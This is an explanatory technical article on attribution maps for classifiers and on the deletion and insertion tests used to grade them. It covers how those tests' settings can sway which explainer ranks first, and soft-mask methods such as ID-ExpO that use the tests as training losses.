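# Training classifiers so that their attributions score well on deletion and insertion tests

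## Attribution maps and what it means for one to be faithful

An attribution map scores each feature of an input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) by how much it contributed to a classifier's prediction. Researchers often grade these maps with deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore the highest-ranked features and track the classifier's output. Since about 2020, some researchers have also used these tests as training objectives, changing the classifier itself until its attribution maps score well. The main open question is whether the resulting maps describe the classifier more accurately or only score better.

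### The classifier and its training

A neural image classifier takes an image's pixel values and computes a raw score for each class on a fixed list, such as "horse", "car" or "train". A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability.

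Training adjusts the network's weights, its internal numerical settings, to lower a loss, which is a number measuring how wrong the outputs are. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which for one photograph equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. If the network gives "horse" a probability of 0.9 on a picture of a horse, the loss is about 0.11, and if it gives 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. An optimiser works out how the loss would change with each weight (the gradient) and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained network, using new data or a modified loss.

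A classifier can be accurate while relying on an irrelevant detail, so it is useful to know what it has learned. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers that both recognised horses with high accuracy in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 images. About one fifth of its horse pictures carry a source tag, a small watermark in a corner. The first classifier, an older, non-neural design that uses Fisher vectors (a statistical summary of image patches), relied mainly on the tag. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture sharply weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". The second classifier, a neural network that the researchers had fine-tuned on the same collection, relied on the horse and rider, and its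 output hardly changed when they removed the tag.

Neural networks can learn the tag as well. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes an experiment on the same dataset with VGG16, a standard image network, in which the tag was again highly relevant to the class "horse". So a neural classifier that labels a tagged photograph "horse" may have used the animal, the tag or both, and we cannot tell which from its accuracy.

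### Explainers

An explainer is a procedure that computes an attribution map from a classifier and an input. For image classifiers, it takes an image and a class and returns one score per pixel position, usually displayed as a heatmap over the image. Four explainers appear repeatedly in work on training classifiers to produce better maps.

Input gradients are the simplest attribution method. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed how much a very slight change in each pixel would change the score for a class such as "horse", and took the size of that change as the pixel's importance. This requires only one backward pass through the network, but the maps tend to be noisy (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026).

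Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works further inside the network. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids, each showing how strongly the layer responds to some visual pattern in different parts of the picture. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly the class score depends on it, adds the grids up and keeps only the positive values, which gives a blurry heatmap of perhaps 14 by 14 cells.

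*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which treats the classifier as a black box. LIME divides a photograph into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of patches, and records the classifier's probability for each masked copy. It then fits a linear model to these probabilities, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses each patch's coefficient as its score.

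KernelSHAP runs the same kind of regression with different weights. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) chose the weights so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. A patch's Shapley value is the change in the output when that patch is added to those already present, averaged over every order in which the patches could be added.

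### Faithfulness, plausibility and annotated regions

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction, whereas plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers often conflate the two and should evaluate them separately. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility so that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model's prediction is correct.

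In the tagged photograph, a map that highlights the horse looks sensible to nearly everyone, but it is unfaithful to the classifier that depends on the tag. A faithful map for that classifier highlights the lower left corner, where the tag is, even though this looks like a malfunction.

Papers on attribution often also report how well maps agree with regions that people have annotated, such as the boxes drawn around objects in many image collections. In the "pointing game", a map scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel falls on an annotated instance of the class. Selvaraju and colleagues reported 70.58% for Grad-CAM and 60.30% for a competing method on a version of this test that also rewarded maps for rejecting classes absent from the picture. These figures measure how well a map locates objects, which is relevant to faithfulness only to the extent that the classifier uses those objects.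 A faithful map of the tag-dependent classifier would highlight the tag and so count as a miss.

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. A faithful explanation can help people recognize a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 named snow as something it might be using. After seeing maps that highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 named snow.

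An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Selvaraju and colleagues observe that a fully faithful explanation of a deep network would arguably be the entire description of the network, which nobody could read. Any map simple enough to be useful leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, because every method will fail a strict yes-or-no standard on some example.

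### Why researchers use proxy tests

Checking a map directly would require comparing it with the true contributions of the features. Yoshikawa and Iwata (2023), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, point out that these contributions are rarely observable, because they lie inside the predictor that the map is meant to explain. Human labels cannot replace them, because people who already knew how the network reached its answer would not need the explanation, and people who do not know can only report what they would expect.

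We sometimes know exactly which features a model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and sparse logistic regressions that used at most ten features for any one input, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. This is evidence for LIME, but only on models that are simple by construction, and a deep network may behave quite differently around an input.

Editing the input, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag, is another partial check. It can confirm that a feature matters, but only if somebody already suspects that feature, and it doesn't test the scores of all the other pixels. The same researchers' fine-tuned network, which recognised horses by the horse and rider, recognised aeroplanes partly by the artificial padding at the image borders. They missed this when they inspected its heatmaps by hand and found it only with an automated analysis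 of the whole dataset.

Most evaluations therefore use proxies that generalise the editing idea by masking features according to the map and measuring the effect on the output. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images one at a time and compared the resulting changes in score with the Grad-CAM map. The rank correlation was 0.254, against 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an older gradient method. This supports their conclusion that Grad-CAM was the more faithful of the two, although a correlation of about 0.25 is low. The deletion and insertion tests are also proxies of this kind. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, heatmap explanations and the erasure tests that check them rely on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption they do not endorse.

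Attribution methods often produce different explanations of the same prediction, and the proxies for faithfulness also give inconsistent results. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a study of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It traces much of the disagreement to choices that users seldom see, such as the value used to replace an absent feature. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that faithfulness tests, too, often give conflicting results for the same maps. A good score on any one proxy is therefore evidence of faithfulness rather than proof, and it becomes weaker evidence once someone optimises for that score.

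### What can be optimised

Someone who wants a better score on such a test can change a single map, the explainer or the classifier.

To change a single map, a method keeps the classifier fixed and searches for the scores that do best for one photograph. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) describes several such methods. Some look for the smallest region that most affects the output, and a more recent one, Metric-Driven Attributions, searches for the order and strength of patch perturbations that give the best test results. These methods are slow because they must repeat the search for every photograph.

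Changing the explainer moves that work into a training phase. Schinagl and colleagues keep the classifier fixed and train a second network to produce maps, using smooth versions of the deletion and insertion scores as its training objective. Guo and colleagues also keep the classifier fixed. They run several existing explainers, discard near-duplicates and low-scoring maps, and train a network partly to imitate the remaining maps and partly to make its scores track the effect of masking. On 12 tasks covering six models and six datasets, their explainer had the best overall results across ten faithfulness measures. They also argue that one map can be optimal on all ten measures, but they assume that a suitable map exists for the classifier.

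That assumption can fail. Suppose a network gives "horse" a probability of 0.9 if it finds either the animal or the tag, and close to 0 if it finds neither. Masking either one alone changes nothing, but masking both lowers the probability by about 0.9. For a map's scores to add up to the effects of masking, the animal and the tag would each have to score 0 and together score about 0.9, which is impossible. KernelSHAP would give each about 0.45, which divides the credit reasonably but wrongly predicts the effect of masking either one alone. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation for LIME to find. When none exists, a better search or explainer does not help.

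Changing the classifier might make such a map faithful. If fine-tuning led the network to depend on the animal alone, a map with 0.9 on the animal and 0 on the tag would be exactly right. The strongest argument for training the classifier is that when a model really does become simpler to describe, a simple explanation of it becomes true. Plumb, Perer and colleagues took this approach early, in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019). They objected that explainers applied after training usually offer "no recourse" when the explanations are poor. Their method, ExpO, adds a term to the training loss (a regulariser) that penalises the model when a linear explanation predicts its behaviour badly at nearby points. On most of their datasets, the error of the explanations fell by at least a quarter, often by more than half, with little or no loss of accuracy. Yoshikawa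 and Iwata's method, ID-ExpO, takes the same approach but uses the insertion and deletion scores in place of that error.

In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) treat such methods as one of three emerging approaches to explanation. They say this approach depends on the beliefs that the approximate measure used in training is close enough to faithfulness and that a model can score better on that measure without predicting worse.

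Even if both beliefs hold, the better explanation describes a different classifier from the original. Plumb and colleagues, for example, used LIME to explain a house-price prediction for the same area from two models, one trained normally and one trained with ExpO. The normal model's explanation gave weight to all 11 features. The ExpO model's explanation gave weight to seven, and the researchers report that its estimates were more accurate. But some of the remaining weights also changed. The weight on the tax rate shrank from −0.3 to −0.1, while the weight on the share of lower-status residents grew from −0.3 to −0.5. The ExpO model's explanation describes that model more accurately, but it would mislead anyone who used it to understand the normal model.

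How much this matters depends on the purpose. A developer who will deploy the new classifier needs explanations only of that classifier, so discarding the old one does no harm. But retraining doesn't help an auditor find out why a system already in use made a particular decision, and it might remove the reliance on the tag that the auditor was looking for. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that the retrained classifier relies on the same features as the old one, since the two original horse classifiers were both accurate but relied on different features.

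These losses also do not favour the animal over the tag. Plumb and colleagues distinguish their aim, the quality of explanations, from that of methods such as Right for the Right Reasons, in which a person specifies which features the model should or should not use. A classifier that depended entirely on the tag would also be easy to describe, and a map showing only the tag would be faithful to it.

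## How the deletion and insertion tests work

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced both tests in *RISE*. They wanted to grade maps without human annotations, because a faithful map scores worse against annotations whenever the classifier uses something outside the annotated object. The paper also introduced an explainer called RISE, which averages many random masks and gives more weight to those that leave the class probability high.

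### The procedure

The deletion test needs a classifier, a photograph, an attribution map for one class (usually the predicted one) and a number of pixels, N, to remove at each step. It runs as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the unaltered photograph and record the probability of the explained class.
2. Set the N highest-ranked pixels to zero, run the classifier on the masked input and record the probability again.
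3. Repeat with the next N pixels until none of the photograph is left.
4. Plot the probabilities against the fraction of pixels removed and take the area under the curve.

If the map gives the highest ranks to the pixels the classifier relied on, the probability drops early and the area is small, so a lower deletion score is better. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restores the original pixels N at a time, in the map's order, until the picture is complete. With a good map, the probability rises early, so a higher insertion score is better.

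Yoshikawa and Iwata write both scores as averages. Let d(s) be the probability of the explained class after s steps of removal, and r(s) the probability after s steps of restoration. With S steps in all:

deletion score = [d(1) + d(2) + … + d(S)] / S

insertion score = [r(1) + r(2) + … + r(S)] / S

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. Some papers also count the starting image. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), for instance, defines the insertion score by the trapezoidal rule, which gives the first and last readings half weight. This shifts the score by the same amount for every map of a given photograph, so it does not affect which map scores best. With 224 steps, the shift is at most about 0.002.

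Petsiuk and colleagues ran both tests on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, using ResNet50, a standard image network. Their explainer scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, LIME scored 0.122 and 0.694, and Grad-CAM scored 0.123 and 0.677.

### A worked example

Suppose an input has only four features, and the classifier's probability for the explained class is

0.1 + 0.4a + 0.2b + 0.1c + 0.1d,

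where each letter is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if a replacement value has taken its place. The full input gets 0.9 and the blank input gets 0.1. Removing a lowers the probability to 0.5, removing b as well lowers it to 0.3, and so on. The table gives the readings for the correct order, for its reverse, and for the average over all possible orders.

| Order | Deletion readings | Deletion score | Insertion readings | Insertion score |
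|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.725 |
| d, c, b, a | 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.475 |
| Random (average) | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.600 |

The scores depend only on the order of the features. A map with the true contributions (0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1) gets the same result as a map with the values 40, 3, 2 and 1, so neither test measures whether a map's numbers are right.

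In this example, the deletion and insertion scores for any order add up to 1 because each feature contributes a fixed amount whatever else is present. The second test therefore adds no information to the first. When features interact, the two tests can give conflicting results.

### The best possible order

Features can be ranked by their Shapley values, which divide the credit for the output among them. Hama, Mase and Owen (2023) showed in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* that this ranking does not always give the best score. The ranking does give the best score for additive models, like the example above, and for monotone functions of additive models, such as logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. In all these models a feature moves the underlying sum by a fixed amount, so removing the features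 with the largest contributions first gives the lowest possible output at every step.

The guarantee fails when features interact. For example, a horse classifier's probability might start at 0.1, rise by 0.5 if the animal, the source tag or both are visible, and rise by 0.3 if a rider is visible. The Shapley values are 0.3 for the rider and 0.25 each for the animal and the tag. Ranking by Shapley value puts the rider first and gives an insertion score of 0.733. The order animal, rider, tag scores 0.8, because restoring the animal first adds 0.5, while restoring the rider first adds only 0.3.

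The result reverses on the deletion test. The rider-first order gets the best possible score, 0.433, while animal, rider, tag gets the worst, 0.533, because removing the animal has no effect while the tag remains. No single map can be best on both tests for this classifier, so a mediocre score on one test does not necessarily mean the map is flawed.

Shapley rankings still do well in practice. Hama and colleagues calculated the expected score of a random order and proposed a variant of the test for regression, where the model outputs a quantity rather than a probability. Their variant measures the area above a straight line. By this criterion, KernelSHAP was the best overall of six explainers on two datasets, though it required a great deal of computation. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a blank input to the real one, was nearly as good and much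 faster.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Researchers who work on text use a closely related pair of measures. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined them for a set of selected words:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the selected words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(selected words alone)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the class it predicted for the full text. A good selection has high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence without those words, and low sufficiency, because the model keeps most of its confidence when given only those words. If we select features a and b in the four-feature example, comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

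For a map that scores every word, DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens (words or pieces of words). If they averaged over every step instead, comprehensiveness would equal the starting confidence minus the deletion score (0.625 in the example), and sufficiency would equal the starting confidence minus the insertion score (0.175). In practice, the text version differs from the image tests mainly in that it stops halfway and takes most of its readings early.

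DeYoung and colleagues also scored random orders, which are often necessary to make sense of the results. On movie reviews, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.187, more than three times the random order's 0.058. Its sufficiency was 0.093, against 0.330 for a random order. On e-SNLI, where the model judges how two sentences are logically related, they tested the model's attention weights as a map. The network computes these weights to combine information from different words. Their sufficiency was 0.583, worse than the random order's 0.487. The measures can also be negative. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, LIME's sufficiency was −0.079, meaning the model was on average more confident when it saw only the selected words than when it saw the whole text.

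Papers also differ on whether a higher or lower score is better. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes or adds 5% of the tokens at each of 20 steps and scores how likely the prediction is to flip to another class, instead of the probability of the original class. Removing important words should cause flips, so a higher deletion score and a lower insertion score are better.

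### Replacement value, step size and stopping point

A network needs a value for every pixel, so the tester has to replace each removed pixel with something. Petsiuk and colleagues start the insertion test from a blurred image, because restoring pixels onto a plain canvas creates sharp edges, and an oval patch might look like a balloon to the classifier. For the deletion test they use a constant value instead of blurring, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Yoshikawa and Iwata suggest using the average colour of the training images as the constant.

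None of these choices is neutral. Black removes nothing from a region that is already black, which rules it out for images with a black background. A network may also detect features in a plain or noisy image that looks empty to a person. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that for most of the replacement values they checked, the network confidently predicted some class from an image filled with only that value. Masked images can also differ from anything in the training data (a distribution shift), which alone can change the output.

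Filling the gap with realistic content from a generative model creates a different problem, because the model can put back the feature that the test removed. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct map ranks the snow first, the test removes it, and the generative model paints in more snow. The husky probability stays high, so the correct map gets a bad score.

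Picard and colleagues computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and found that the ranking of the methods changed considerably with the replacement value. Insertion rankings were more stable. The researchers also proved that the best methods for deletion depend on the replacement even for linear models. If the replacement is zero, removing a pixel changes the output by the pixel's weight times its value, so the best methods, such as integrated gradients, take both into account. If the tester instead adds random noise to the pixel, the output changes by the weight times the noise. The pixel's own value then doesn't matter, and the best methods use only the gradient.

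The main consideration in choosing a step size is computation. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so removing one at a time would take about 50,000 runs of the classifier for each map, while removing 224 at a time takes 224 runs. Larger steps give a coarser curve, which makes similar maps harder to tell apart. Very small steps have another drawback, because changing one or a few pixels can sometimes alter a network's output disproportionately.

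Testers also differ in how many pixels they replace. Most replace all of them, but Yoshikawa and Iwata cite studies that stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50%, on the grounds that a small part of the image often decides the classification. Stopping early leaves the lower part of the ranking untested. In the four-feature example, a test that stopped after one step would give the same score to every map that ranks feature a first.

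Even when the test runs to the end, the first pixels removed or inserted largely determine both scores, according to *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021). These early inputs are close to the original photograph in deletion and to the blank image in insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) adds that more spread-out maps score better on insertion, because the first pixels restored then bring in evidence from several parts of the image, while sharper maps do better on deletion. Both papers prefer deletion because it tests the classifier on inputs that resemble real ones. This preference also favored the explainers they proposed, which did better on deletion than on insertion, but the argument for it is reasonable.

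### Choosing settings to get a result

In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) studied how much someone could manipulate a deletion-style evaluation by choosing among settings that are all common in published work. They used three step sizes and three replacements (two kinds of random noise, and blurring), each with and without first rescaling the map's scores, for 18 combinations in total. They compared KernelSHAP, input gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs.

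Changing only how the removed pixels were replaced sometimes changed which attribution method came first. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, input gradients came first when uniform noise replaced the pixels, with a score of 20.23 against 25.19 for LRP (lower is better). With blurring instead of noise, LRP came first with 19.31 and input gradients scored 22.96.

The researchers then searched for the settings that would most favour each explainer over its rivals. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three win:

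| Explainer the settings were chosen to favour | LRP | Input gradients | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Input gradients | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Some of these margins are tiny, and the results on ImageNet were harder to change. Input gradients stayed first there whichever explainer the researchers tried to favour, though their lead over KernelSHAP could shrink from 3.79 points to 0.45. The researchers used only 100 ImageNet photographs.

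Wickstrøm and colleagues also report that they could greatly improve a single explainer's score, for example from 25.20 to 7.86 for LRP on MNIST. A larger step size could explain some of this improvement. A score of 25 cannot be an average probability, so the areas were apparently not divided by the number of steps, and in that case doubling the step size roughly halves any map's score. The changes in ranking are better evidence, because all three explainers were tested with the same settings.

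One proposed remedy is to rank the explainers under every combination of settings and average the ranks. Across four datasets, this put LRP slightly ahead of KernelSHAP, with input gradients last. Averaging makes it harder to pick a favourable setting, but it takes much more computation, and someone still has to decide which settings to include.

### The classifier's own confidence

The scores also depend on the classifier, even when the map is equally accurate. Suppose a second classifier gives exactly half the probability that the four-feature classifier gives on every input. It relies on the same features in the same proportions, so a, b, c, d is still the right order. But the deletion score falls from 0.275 to about 0.14, which looks better, and the insertion score falls from 0.725 to about 0.36, which looks worse.

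Petsiuk and colleagues found a similar pattern, with all four explainers they tested scoring lower on both measures with VGG16 than with ResNet50. For RISE, the deletion score was 0.098 with VGG16 and 0.108 with ResNet50, and the insertion score was 0.666 with VGG16 and 0.727 with ResNet50. They describe the ResNet50 scores as better and attribute this to ResNet50 being the better classifier, but their figures show better scores only for insertion.

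Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, measured how much a classifier's confidence can affect its scores on these tests. Zhang pruned a vision transformer, a common type of image network, by setting most of its weights to zero. Pruned networks usually need fine-tuning to recover their accuracy, so Zhang also fine-tuned an unpruned copy in the same way as a control. The fine-tuning used ordinary cross-entropy, with no term for explanations. Zhang then ran both tests on 2,000 photographs, divided each score by the classifier's confidence on the unmasked photograph, and repeated the tests with random pixel orders.

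| | Original | Fine-tuned | Pruned by 90% and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on unmasked photographs | 0.775 | 0.889 | 0.591 |
| Insertion score | 0.599 | 0.708 | 0.354 |
| Insertion score divided by confidence | 0.770 | 0.790 | 0.577 |
| Insertion score, random order | 0.394 | 0.384 | 0.093 |
| Deletion score | 0.216 | 0.210 | 0.084 |
| Deletion score divided by confidence | 0.265 | 0.223 | 0.131 |
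| Deletion score, random order | 0.394 | 0.385 | 0.093 |

Fine-tuning alone, with no attempt to improve the maps, raised the insertion score by 0.109, even though the classifier's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 81.6%. When the scores were divided by the classifier's confidence, the rise was only 0.020. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from the classifier becoming more confident.

The random-order scores complicate this conclusion. The insertion score's lead over a random order grew from 0.20 to 0.32, while the lead on deletion stayed at 0.18. Dividing by confidence is a fair correction if greater confidence raises the whole curve in proportion, as in the example of the timid classifier. But here the random-order scores fell slightly while confidence rose, so the curves did not scale in proportion. Subtracting the random-order score has the opposite weakness, because a more confident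 classifier has more room above the random level. The two corrections measure different things, so a paper that compares classifiers should report both.

The pruned network shows why the comparison with a random order is needed. Its raw deletion score of 0.084 is by far the best of the three, but removing pixels at random gives 0.093. The network's confidence collapses when almost any pixels are removed, and Zhang concludes that the low score reflects fragility rather than better explanations.

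Classifiers also differ in the best score that any map could reach. Suppose the four features contributed 0.2 each instead of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Every order would then have a deletion score of 0.4, even that of a perfectly accurate map. For the original classifier, the order b, a, c, d is wrong but scores 0.325, so comparing raw scores between the two classifiers would rank the wrong map above the right one. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) argues that this problem affects the averaged form of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and that it undermines comparisons between models in many influential studies. The paper proposes normalising the scores to allow for each model's upper and lower limits, though this takes a lot of computation.

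## Turning the tests into a training loss

An optimiser can lower a loss only if small changes in the weights cause small changes in the loss. A classifier's weights affect its deletion and insertion scores through the probability it gives to each masked input and through the attribution map, which decides what the test masks. The first effect is smooth, so an optimiser can use it directly, but the second is not, because the test ranks the features by attribution and cuts the ranking off after the top s.

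### Why the cut-off gives no gradient

Take an input with four features and attributions of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. At the first step of the insertion test, the mask is 1, 0, 0, 0, which keeps the first feature and replaces the other three. If training raised the second attribution from 0.5 to 0.6, the mask would stay the same, and so would the masked input and the classifier's output. The mask would change only when the second attribution reached 0.8, where it would jump to 0, 1, 0, 0. The gradient with respect to the attributions is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump, so it gives the optimiser no information about whether a larger change would help.

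The same problem arises in any network that picks the k largest of a set of numbers. Sander, Puigcerver and colleagues (2023) write in *Fast, Differentiable and Sparse Top-k* that such networks are hard to train with backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, because the selection is discontinuous.

One option is to keep the hard cut-off and train only through the first effect. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) does this for text, using losses based on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The classifier learns to depend on whichever words currently rank highest, but these losses don't directly train the ranking. To make up for this, one version uses a single text encoder for both the classifier and the network that scores the words, so training one also changes the other.

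ID-ExpO (Yoshikawa and Iwata, AISTATS 2024) replaces the hard cut-off with a smooth one, so gradients can also pass through the attribution map if the explainer is differentiable.

### The soft mask

At step s, Yoshikawa and Iwata place a threshold t midway between the s-th and the (s+1)-th largest attributions. A feature with attribution φ then gets the mask value

m = 1 / (1 + exp(−T × (φ − t)))

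This is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 at the threshold and approaches 1 far above it and 0 far below it. A higher temperature T makes the curve steeper and the mask sharper, and an infinite T would give the hard mask of the original test. In the insertion input, each pixel becomes m times its original value plus (1 − m) times the replacement value. The deletion input swaps the two weights.

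ID-ExpO calculates a separate temperature for every sample:

T = (number of distinct attributions − 1) / (highest attribution − lowest attribution)

T is 1 divided by the average gap between neighbouring attributions. For the four-feature input, T is 3 / 0.7, or about 4.29. At s = 1, the threshold is (0.8 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.65. The table shows how much of each original feature remains.

| Attribution | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
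|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, hard mask | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insertion, soft mask | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Deletion, hard mask | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deletion, soft mask | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

Raising the second attribution from 0.5 to 0.6 now has an effect. The threshold moves to 0.70, and the first two insertion values change from 0.66 and 0.34 to 0.61 and 0.39. The classifier's output shifts slightly, so the optimiser can measure whether the change was an improvement.

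A much sharper mask would be closer to the real test, but it would bring back the original problem. With T = 100, the first two mask values would be within a millionth of 1 and 0, respectively, but the sensitivity of the first mask value to its own attribution, with the threshold held fixed, would fall from about 0.97 to about 0.00003. Yoshikawa and Iwata choose T to keep the mask values away from 0 and 1. *Differentiable Fast Top-K Selection for Large-Scale Recommendation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sigmoid and midpoint threshold to train recommendation systems. It describes the same trade-off between sharpness and gradient size, and reports stable results as long as the temperature was not extreme.

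The mask's blur depends on how the attributions are spread. In the image experiments with LIME, ID-ExpO divides each picture into 64 patches. If their attributions were evenly spaced, the patches on either side of the threshold would get mask values of 0.62 and 0.38, the next pair 0.82 and 0.18, and the pair after that 0.92 and 0.08. Only four patches would then have values between 0.1 and 0.9. If instead one patch scored 1 and the other 63 were spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, the high score would widen the range and lower T. With the threshold in the middle of those 63 scores, more than 40 patches would have mask values between 0.1 and 0.9.

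Ties blur the mask in a similar way. Grad-CAM sets all negative values to zero, so many cells in its maps can have an attribution of exactly 0. When the cut-off falls among those cells, the threshold is also 0, and they all get a mask value of 0.5.

### Training on blends

The classifier therefore trains on blends of the original and the replacement, while the test uses hard masks. In the four-feature example, the training input for insertion contains the top feature at about two thirds of its strength and a faint version of the second. The training input for deletion still contains about a third of the top feature, which the test would remove completely.

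Soft masks change the readings. For the earlier classifier, whose output is 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.2b + 0.1c + 0.1d, the first insertion and deletion readings are both 0.50 with hard masks. With soft masks, they are 0.45 and 0.55 if the classifier responds in proportion to a partly blended feature. A real network may not respond in proportion, and it might recognise a faded horse almost as confidently as a normal one. A good training loss therefore does not guarantee a good test score. Yoshikawa and Iwata report results on the original tests, which use hard masks.

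The mask values also don't add up to the number of features the step should keep. In the example, they total 1.21 instead of 1. Zhu and colleagues accept this because an exact total would require more computation. To get an exact total, Schinagl and colleagues build a square table of how well each attribution matches each position in the ranking. They add random noise so that training explores different orders, then repeatedly rescale the rows and columns until each sums to 1. Adding up the rows for the first k positions gives a soft mask whose values total k. The table has as many rows and columns as there are features, so they rank the regions of a coarse grid instead of individual pixels.

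Training can also use hard masks without losing the gradient. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, use a hard mask to compute the classifier's output, but use the gradient of a sigmoid to work out how to change the attributions. The gradient is only approximate, but the classifier never processes a blend. They point out that this matters for text, because a partly masked word may not be a valid input. Their trained explainer had the best average difference between insertion and deletion scores of the nine methods they compared, at 0.494, against 0.422 for RISE.

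Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, instead found continuous masks more effective than hard ones when they optimised the insertion curve for single images. They too computed the final scores with hard masks. Both teams kept the classifier frozen, so neither result shows which kind of mask is better for training the classifier.

### The insertion and deletion losses

Let p be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class on the unaltered input. Let r(s) and d(s) be its probabilities for the same class on the soft insertion and deletion inputs at step s. With natural logarithms, the two losses of Yoshikawa and Iwata are

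insertion loss = −[log r(1) + log r(2) + … + log r(S)] / S

deletion loss = −[log(p / d(1)) + log(p / d(2)) + … + log(p / d(S))] / S

The insertion loss is small when the classifier recognises the class from the top features alone. The deletion loss is small when removing those features makes the classifier much less confident in that class. Both losses use the correct label, whereas the tests usually use the class the classifier predicted, which may be wrong.

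The steps stop after covering 30% or 50% of the features. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs are 32 by 32 pixels, the Grad-CAM version advances 16 pixels at a time, so covering half of the 1,024 pixels takes 32 steps for each loss. Other methods reduce computation by sampling. Schinagl and colleagues use 16 steps per image, and Møller and colleagues draw six cut-offs at random, which gives the right area on average.

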